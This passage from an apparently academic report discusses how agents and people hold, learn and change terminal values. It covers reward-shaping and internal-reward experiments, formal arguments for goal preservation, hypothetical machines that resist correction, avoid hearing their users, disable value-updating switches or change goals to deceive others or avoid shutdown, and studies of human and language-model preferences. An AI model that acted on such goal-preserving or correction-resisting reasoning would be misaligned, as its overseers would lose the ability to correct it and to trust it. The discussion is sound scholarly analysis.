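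Designers had met the same problem in rewards they wrote by hand. One program that earned points for hitting targets along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Another, which learned to ride a bicycle with rewards for getting closer to a goal, circled the goal without reaching it. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The program loses the reward for getting closer whenever it moves away, so going in circles earns nothing. In the three-state example, the program could receive 1 for arriving at the instrumental goal, nothing for staying there, and −1 for leaving, on top of the true rewards. It would then have no reason to stay. This works because the designer knows which rewards are for progress. A program that learns from Alice's choices would first have to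 work out which of her preferences are about means.

### When aiming at the end is a poor method

Sometimes the best way to achieve an end is to care about something else for its own sake, although so far in this report treating a means as an end has been a fault or at least a risk. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that a person who thinks too much about getting pleasure will get less of it. For example, someone may play a game for the excitement without caring beforehand whether he wins. But he won't feel much excitement unless he comes to want to win while playing, so for an hour or two he needs an end that he doesn't otherwise have.

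Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2011 study by the psychologist Iris Mauss and colleagues, women read either an article that praised happiness or a similar article about something else, then watched a cheerful film clip. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the clip less. The study measured a passing mood in a laboratory, so it only modestly supports a claim about how to live.

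Sidgwick didn't think the paradox made pleasure an impossible goal. People often forget their ends while pursuing the means, more than is good for them, so he saw no reason why someone who wanted pleasure couldn't forget it to the right extent. The paradox does create a difficulty for Salamon's advice, since she complains that people spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without tracking which activities they actually enjoy. Someone who rated his pleasure every ten minutes would probably spoil his Saturday, but he could think about what he had enjoyed on Sunday and plan the next week differently. Nguyen's method of checking up on a step count after a few months avoids the problem in much the same way.

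Parfit discussed a broader version in *Reasons and Persons*. He called an aim *indirectly self-defeating* if a person would do worse at it by always trying to achieve it. In his example, a writer wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she cared only about her own good, she would work less, but she would also find her work boring, which would be even worse for her. So even if her own good is what matters, she has reason to go on caring about her books more than about herself.

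Parfit thought this didn't refute the theory that a person should do whatever is best for herself, because the theory itself tells her to keep the motive that is best for her to have. But she will sometimes work late when she knows that she should stop. On the theory, she then acts irrationally, though from a motive that it would be irrational for her to lose. Parfit accepted that the act is irrational and the motive rational, since the first judgement is about what she does tonight and the second is about what kind of person she should be, though a critic may find the combination odd.

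Cases like these make the broken-link test harder to interpret. In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), Railton described a *sophisticated hedonist*, who wants a happy life but doesn't aim at happiness in everything he does. Suppose he visits a sick friend because the friend is lonely, not for his own pleasure, and would go even if he expected a dull afternoon. But if he became convinced that close friendships would make his whole life miserable, he would try to live differently. His friend's welfare looks like an end if we break only the link between this visit and his pleasure, because he still goes, but it looks like a means if we break the link between friendship and his happiness altogether. He values his friend's welfare rather as people value Korsgaard's frying pans, for their own sake but only on a condition.

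### Programs that do better with a different goal

The same question arises for anyone who builds a machine to pursue a goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether the machine should have the same goal as its designer. They argued that a program with limited memory, foresight or understanding will often achieve more of the designer's goal if it has a different goal of its own. They tested this in five experiments, the first four of which used a simulated bird looking for worms.

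In the first experiment, the bird lived on a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, from none to nine, and it sometimes needed eight to foresee a meal. When the worm was further away than the bird could plan, a bird that cared only about eating had no reason to prefer any direction, so it wandered at random.

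The researchers then gave the bird a second reward for taking an action it hadn't recently taken in the same square. This reward was 1 − 1/n, where n was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action there. They tried many weightings of the two rewards and, for each planning limit, picked the one that led to the most worms. With no planning, the second reward made no difference, because the bird acted at random anyway. With eight or more steps of planning, a bird rewarded only for eating already behaved perfectly. Between those limits, the second reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

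In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see the worm only when they were on the same square and couldn't remember which corridors it had already searched. The third and fourth experiments gave the bird a mistaken picture of its surroundings. In one, the bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room. A bird that cared only about eating kept going in and out of the same side of the room, expecting to sometimes come out on the other side. In the other experiment, a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird kept trying to push past the fan, although walking around it was quicker.

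For the dark room and the fan, the researchers used different extra rewards. They penalised the bird for being where its predictions had been poor, and gave it a small reward for trying things it had seldom tried. The average numbers of worms per step were:

| | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Cares only about eating | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
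| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent for comparison | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than acting at random. With the best internal reward, which weighted doing something new at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, it ate about one every 13 steps. The comparison bird, which could keep track of where it had searched, ate about one every nine steps.

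The extra rewards didn't correct the birds' mistakes. The bird in the dark-room experiment still misunderstood the room, but it now disliked going there, so it took the long way round. Rewards chosen for the dark room also worked well with the fan, and vice versa. A single rounded set of weights scored 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 with the fan, which is some evidence that the researchers hadn't just fitted the rewards to one maze.

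The fifth experiment used a standard problem that the researchers hadn't designed, in which a program learns to swing a jointed arm above a line. The program's designer wanted it to do this in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the program for the height of the arm's tip improved its results at all but the coarsest level of detail in its representation of the problem.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal different from its designer's, since it could pursue the designer's goal perfectly. This fits the first experiment, where the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan far enough ahead. It also bears on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, where Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an agent wanting only to pass on its genes would starve unless it also wanted food for its own sake. A good enough planner would eat to have descendants.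 But animals don't plan that well, and Sorg and colleagues suggest thinking of evolution as a designer that gave them rewards of their own.

The conjecture wouldn't cover Sidgwick's game player. The designer's goal in these experiments was for the bird to eat worms, and eating a worm serves that goal whatever the bird wanted. The game player's goal is his own excitement, which depends on his wanting to win, so even a perfect planner would need that desire. Parfit's writer may be more like the birds. She would be better off if she could care about her books and still stop work before she became exhausted, but she lacks the self-control.

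These experiments and the three-state example don't contradict each other, although in both a program gets rewards for something its designer wants only as a means. In the three-state example, the program can stay at the instrumental goal and be rewarded again at every step. The bird's reward for doing something new falls to zero if it repeats the same action in the same square at every step, so it has to keep moving. More importantly, Sorg and colleagues chose the internal rewards by running the birds and counting the worms, which they could do because they had a precise statement of what they wanted. Someone who learns a reward from Alice's choices has no count like this to check it against.

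Later researchers found ways for a program to adjust its internal reward as it learns. In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh tried this on Atari games and simulated robots, and the programs with an added internal reward did better on most tasks, but not all. Their method also relies on the designer's reward, because the program adjusts its internal reward to improve its score on the designer's.

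## Whether a rational agent should let its terminal values change

The designers of these programs decided how their rewards would change. An agent that could change its own terminal values would have to make that decision itself, and it would have only its present values to judge by. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would therefore protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom agreed. As *Institutional AI* (2026) restates his point, an agent is more likely to work towards its present final goals in the future if it still has them then. The argument for this *goal preservation* has five steps:

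1. An agent chooses between actions by its present values.
2. Changing its values is one of these actions, so it judges the change by its present values too.
3. What it does later will depend on the values it has then.
4. A later self with different values will usually do less for the present ones.
5. So the agent usually has reason to keep its values as they are.

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips. It makes 100 objects a day and has enough steel for ten days. After the first day, it can press a button that would make it want thumbtacks instead. There will be 1,000 paperclips if it leaves the button alone, and 100 paperclips and 900 thumbtacks if it presses it. When it decides, it still cares only about paperclips, so it compares 1,000 with 100 and doesn't press. If it had pressed, it would have been glad afterwards, because by its new values 900 thumbtacks are far better than none.

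The argument is only about what the agent has reason to do, given the values it has when it chooses. It doesn't show that paperclips are a better goal than thumbtacks, because a thumbtack machine would refuse to become a paperclip machine for the same reason.

### What the agent has to foresee

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument mathematically. At each step, the agent acts on the world and picks its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

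In their example, a program plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. Whether it sends the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games when it tries and would win none if it stopped caring, and that each game counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so playing properly forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent, which would value the program's options as follows:

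| Type of agent | Judges future games by | Expects future moves to come from | Leave itself alone | Send the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present way of choosing | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present way of choosing | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future self | 6 | 0.6 |

The *hedonistic* agent sends the command, because every game will then count as a perfect success. Theorem 14 in the paper proves that no other policy has a higher value for such an agent. The agent would send it even if it foresaw how its play would change, because losses would also count as perfect successes.

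The *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal but doesn't see that changing itself will affect how it plays. It expects to win 60% of the time either way, so it is indifferent to the change and might ruin itself by accident (Theorem 15). People are often in this position. Someone who buys a step counter may not foresee that she will one day skip the opera for the sake of her count.

The *realistic* agent also judges by its present goal, but it knows that its future self will act on whatever goal it has then. If it sends the command during a game it is still trying to win, it can expect 0.6 from that game and nothing afterwards, so it refuses. By Theorem 16, any changes a realistic agent makes are harmless as judged by its original goal. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would play worse after any one of them has a lower expected utility than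 staying as it is, and the agent won't choose it. The same reasoning applies to the successor it does choose, and to every later one. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster.

This result is about harm as the original utility function measures it. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist correction. The theorem also doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to report wins that never happened, because that changes what the program observes and not its utility function. The model assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it.

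### When a change serves the present values

The fourth step of the argument is only that a later self with different values will *usually* do less for the present ones. According to Miller and colleagues, Omohundro described three situations in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent might care what the function is like, need a lot of resources to store it, or get better treatment from others by changing it.

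Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this, so she has a value about her own values. Losing the spiteful desire would satisfy her wish, but it would also make the colleague's suffering, which she currently wants, less likely. Whether she has reason to change depends on whether the wish or the desire matters more to her.

The burden of keeping a value can also outweigh what keeping it achieves. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that has one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, half of its utility function is useless, and it might delete that half to save memory. Amelia's hopeless wish to get on with her mother is a human example, since she would lose little by giving it up, even by the standard of the wish itself.

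Miller and colleagues focus mostly on how an agent's change of goal affects others. They say an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

Suppose a steel supplier who likes thumbtacks offers to triple the paperclip machine's steel if he is sure that it cares equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. If the machine changes its goal and convinces him, it will make 300 objects a day for the remaining nine days, half of them paperclips. Including the 100 from the first day, it will make 1,450 paperclips, compared with 1,000 if it keeps its original goal. But if it changes and he doesn't believe it, it will make only 50 paperclips a day, for a total of 550. So changing its goal yields more paperclips on average only if the chance of convincing him is more than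 a half.

A promise to make thumbtacks wouldn't be enough, because the machine's best option would be to fool the supplier, take the steel and make 2,800 paperclips. The supplier knows this, so he will look for evidence that is hard to fake, which gives the machine a reason to make its code easy for him to read.

Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip machine that gives its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips so that they won't turn it off. Later it also gives weight to the rest of humanity and makes its goals more transparent. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But a machine that quickly became the most powerful agent would not need to change its goal to please anyone.

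An agent can also gain by changing its goal so that it bargains more stubbornly. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80. If both have changed themselves this way, neither gets anything. Making itself honest can also backfire on an agent. Suppose a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if he can't tell. A machine that could not lie would tell the attacker whenever the castle was strong, so he would take its silence as a sign of weakness. If the machine loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average if it is honest, but only 10 if it is a known liar.

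Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example in which an agent is coerced into changing its terminal value. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying would result in more paperclips, so the machine obeys. Häggström notes that this reasoning holds under both causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under a newer theory whose supporters designed it partly to resist blackmail.

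A series of changes to an agent's goals can end in disaster even if each change seems worthwhile. In another case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The machine that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them. When it joined the alliance, it could have guarded against this by including in its new goal a strong dislike of any further change that would be worse by its original goal.

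Miller and colleagues think fierce competition could have a similar effect. If many machines have the same technology, and any that falls slightly behind dies, each will have to give up more and more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Unless they can agree to limit the competition, the survivors will end up with almost the same goal. Each would keep hardly any of its original values, even though it accepted only changes that served the values it had at the time.

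Bostrom also notes that an agent that follows evidential decision theory might adopt a new terminal goal of helping similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because this would be evidence that they will do the same for it. But he points out that it could get the same result by acting at each moment as if it had this goal.

### Learning values and changing them

The argument for goal preservation might seem to imply that Ruth shouldn't try to find out whether she values company or discovery, since she may come to want something different. But finding out what one values need not change it. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) makes this distinction precise for machines. Dewey's agent doesn't start with a single utility function. It has many possible ones and a rule that says how probable each is, given everything that has happened. If h is a complete history of what the agent does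 and observes, the expected utility of an action A is:

EU(A) = Σ P(h | A) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The inner sum runs over the possible utility functions U, and the outer sum over the possible histories. As the agent learns, the probabilities change, but the formula stays the same. The agent always tries to do well by whichever utility function is right, much as Ruth does.

Suppose a robot makes breakfast for a woman who is 60% likely to want tea and 40% likely to want coffee, and it cares only about giving her what she wants. Making tea without asking is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1, so the robot asks. A second robot wants to make tea, but its designers have arranged for its goal to switch to making coffee if she asks for coffee. Judged by its current goal, making tea at once is worth 1. Asking is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that it will end up making coffee, so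 this robot prefers not to hear her answer.

Both robots will make coffee if she asks for it, but they differ in whether they want to hear from her beforehand. The second robot would also like to disable the switch. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. So a rational agent can welcome evidence about its values and still resist having them changed.

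The line between learning a value and changing it is less clear when the agent can influence the evidence. Suppose coffee is more trouble to make, so the first robot talks the woman into wanting tea. If its rule treats whatever she says at breakfast as evidence of what she wanted all along, the robot counts this as learning, though it has changed what she wants. Under a better rule, the robot would estimate what she would have said if nobody had tried to influence her. But nearly everything people come to want depends on somebody's influence, so the designers would have to decide which kinds to allow. People have the same trouble telling whether a novel that makes them more selfish has revealed their values or changed them.

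The distinction is also less clear when there was nothing definite to learn. If several careers would have suited Kate equally well, medical school gave her a new value rather than revealing an old one. Still, unlike the paperclip machine, she would have welcomed the change beforehand, because it gave her something she already wanted.

Bostrom points out that an agent may have to restate its goal when it changes its view of what the world contains. Suppose a man wants his ancestors' spirits to be at peace and then stops believing in spirits. He might decide that he wanted to honour his family's memory, or that the goal no longer applies. His old goal may not determine which is right, and then he is partly learning what he cared about and partly choosing it.

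### The timing objection

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, their term for instrumental rationality, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusions to apply to agents with almost any end. Southan and colleagues argue that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

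*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* uses an example that a critic simplifies in an online discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She doesn't press it. On the first day, she has the goal and paints. On the second day, she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer has the goal. So she never seems to neglect a goal while she has it.

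The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and knows that pressing is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will lack the means it needs later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

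The critic answers that means-rationality requires people to take the necessary means, whether or not they later count as having failed. This seems right. If a man wants to keep his bicycle and knows that somebody will steal it unless he locks it, he is irrational to leave it unlocked, even if he will have forgotten about it by the time it is gone.

Broome's version of the rule, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out in full, supports part of each side's case. It concerns what a person intends and believes at a single time. If Marian intends on the first day to have a blue wall, and believes she will get one only if she now intends to press the button, she must intend to press it. She breaks the rule if she keeps the goal that day but lets it lapse overnight. But because the rule has wide scope, she could also obey it by giving up the goal at once. The rule allows her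 to change her mind, though she has a reason not to while she wants a blue wall.

Southan grants that preserving a goal is usually useful and can be rational, and claims only that giving one up is not instrumentally irrational. The paper doesn't predict what any agent will do.

Some critics thought the paper was about very short-sighted agents. Suppose a paperclip machine has two actions that each make ten paperclips today, and one of them also changes its goal to making cakes. A machine that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all future paperclips will keep its goal. Southan replied that the agents need not be short-sighted. An agent could look ahead and judge the future by its present goal, but treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal when the failure happens.

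Some human desires do work like this. A man who plans to see a film tonight won't mind if he loses interest by the evening, because he wants to see it only if he still feels like it. But a mother who wants her child to be safe would refuse a pill that stopped her caring, even though she wouldn't mind once she had taken it. The timing objection is convincing only for desires like the man's. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, whether or not it still cares about them, has the mother's kind of desire.

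It is also hard to say how an agent that ignores such failures should choose. In Southan's example, Ronya wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday, and on this way of counting she hasn't failed. But suppose there was a one in ten chance she would be too full to eat it. If she had kept the goal, she might have failed at it, so an agent that counts only its failures has reason to give up every goal it might not achieve. She could avoid this by counting successes as well, but then she would have reason to keep the goal, since keeping it gives her a nine in ten chance of success and giving it up gives her none.

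### Whether an intelligent agent would revise its goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. This implies that a paperclip machine with no instrumental reason to change its goal could go on caring about paperclips even if it were highly intelligent. Bostrom means that most such combinations are logically possible, not that a machine with a given goal would be easy to build. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every combination is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each is possible in some environment. Their cases of machines that change their own goals to influence others count only against the strong version.

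Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. As Häggström explains, when these people say that a superintelligent machine would be beyond human control, they mean one far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean by "intelligence" only skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon think a machine that was superintelligent in the first sense would also be good at ethics, so it would reflect on its goal and see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong.

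Müller and Cannon give the example of a machine that wants to win at the board game Go. Critics of its makers suppose it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or even by killing all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that killing all humans is bad, and they think it arbitrary to suppose that it couldn't.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals and sometimes would, though how often might depend on its design. But to revise its goal, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to produce paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each goal would lead to.

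He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from having grounds to accept it. More intelligence would make an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will rightly reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when the killing doesn't affect the number of wins. If it means "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", the machine may accept the claim and still not care.

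The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't realise that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for this reason, its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

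He thinks their conclusion would follow if three controversial claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that they all are, but doesn't rule it out. The last claim is the hardest to establish from the machine's intelligence, because people often fail to do what they know they ought to do, and they don't seem to fail for lack of intelligence.

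Müller and Cannon's case is stronger for agents with several ends or vague ones. The doctor who worked out what her patient's good consisted of, and Harriet, who wishes she were less spiteful, can revise their ends by reflecting on other things they care about, without needing objective moral truths. Häggström suggests that people are more flexible than his machine partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any.

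Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at a single point shared by all intelligent agents if the three moral claims are true. There may also be a middle position, in which the path could settle at a limited number of points and the goals an agent ended up with would depend on the ones it started with.

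## Whether people and AI systems have terminal values to find

Häggström doubts whether people have final goals at all, which matters because an agent can't discover its terminal values if it has none. Psychologists and AI researchers have done many experiments that bear on this question, though few of the experiments were designed to study terminal values.

If an agent has a terminal value, we would expect its choices to be consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Its answers should stay roughly the same when someone rewords the question. The agent should also pass the broken-link test, which means it still wants the thing after learning that the thing leads to nothing else it wants.

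Consistent and stable answers don't show that someone values a thing for its own sake. We also need the broken-link test, which checks whether the person would still want the thing if it no longer led to something else they want. An art dealer who cares only about resale prices can rank a thousand paintings consistently and give the same ranking however you ask, but he would lose interest in all of them if nobody ever bought paintings again. Inconsistent answers don't show that someone has no terminal values either, since people can be tired, careless or bad at describing what they want.

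### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who said later that they had suspected something.

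The others explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although only the woman he had rejected was wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 volunteers to rate twelve statements about either general principles or current issues from 1 to 9. When a volunteer turned the page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

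The experimenter then asked the volunteers to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Of them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when they had given a statement the highest or lowest rating, they missed the reversal about a third of the time.

These experiments test memory and attention as well as values. A person who sees his own mark next to a sentence has good reason to think he agreed with it, and may not read it carefully. But many people went on to argue for the reversed statement, which would probably make someone with a firmly held value uncomfortable.

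Accepting the swap can also change what people want later. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces, and those who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to pick it. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that false feedback about people's political attitudes could shift those attitudes for at least a week.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues challenged the idea that people can't observe their own reasons in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). They repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the person recall in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, people noticed 80% of the swaps. This suggests that people often have access to what led to a choice but don't normally use it, although the interview may simply have helped them remember the chosen face.

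### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied a different kind of inconsistency in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). A typical pair of bets in this research is:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

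Many people would rather play a safe bet than a long shot, but put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 73% priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Only 17% ever did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher.

Such a person could lose money for nothing. Suppose he is willing to buy or sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. You sell him the long shot for $5, let him exchange it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for $3.50. He has lost $1.50 and has neither bet.

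Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain it away in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that people had too little at stake to think carefully, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. The reversals persisted even when people played for real money.

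Later work made the effect look less like a defect in what people want. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded that only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences, and that most came from people overpricing the long shot. People probably give the $16 more weight when they have to name a price than when they only have to choose. The same year, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that reversals largely disappeared after an experimenter had used people's inconsistent answers to take their money a few times.

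### Values built on request, or badly reported

Slovic and many other psychologists think that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, a person works out an answer from whatever the question draws to his attention, instead of consulting a stored ranking of the bets, so a different question can lead to a different answer. Plott argued instead that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback, so their first answers may be poor reports of what they want.

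The Chus' result fits either reading. Their participants may have found out which bet they really preferred, or they may have only learned to stop losing money to the experimenter. If people who start with different answers end up with the same ones after practice, there was probably something for them to discover.

People can also be consistent about values they have just made up. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for various products. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler computer accessory, so each student's bids looked sensible. The size of this effect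 is uncertain, since Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a weaker effect when they repeated another experiment from the paper in 2014.

Each reading is probably right about some things. Few people have decided what a keyboard is worth, and they don't need to until they shop for one. It would be more surprising if Ruth's wish to live near her friends depended on the last two digits of a number. But the moral survey shows that people can be wrong about their own opinions, even ones they gave the strongest possible rating.

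All these experiments are better evidence of how people report and explain their preferences than of whether they have terminal values. None of them separated what people chose from what it would lead to, and a bet is only a means to money anyway. But they do give Ruth a reason to distrust Hume's method of asking herself why she wants each thing, since people readily give reasons for choices they never made.

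### What language models prefer

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of human writing how to continue text. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called *post-training*, to answer usefully and behave as they want. Researchers can ask the model thousands of questions about its preferences in a day.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and required it to pick the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times, in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer. Then they looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability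 that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x's utility averages 1 and y's averages 0, each with a variance of 1/2, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60% of the time.

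In one test, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed. Larger models were more averse to having their stronger preferences reversed. We would expect this if the argument for goal preservation is right, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

Their most widely discussed result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same eleven countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

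The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o valued all lives equally. Developers train models to give inoffensive answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had observed that the model might deny such preferences if asked about them directly. The forced ranking doesn't show a strong preference either, because a model that is almost indifferent still has to pick something. A better test would be to offer ten American lives against one Japanese life and allow "no preference". A model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would have some reason to give the neutral answer there, but not when comparing one life with one life.

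Khan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in opinion surveys. They gave five models 180 questions from international polls and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries among human respondents. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters. Their preferences changed when they had to explain their reasoning first. Their preferences for some cultural traits also changed when the researchers asked them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

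Mazeika and colleagues' own checks had produced results that looked much more stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside long records of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But the model always had to pick one of two outcomes in these checks, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer it could give.

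Sometimes a model picks the option labelled A regardless of which outcome that is. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how it expresses indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever was labelled A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it consistently took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it consistently took the car. This is good evidence that the habit can hide a sensible preference. But averaging over both orders only corrects for the effect of order, and doesn't show how the model would have answered if it had been allowed not to choose.

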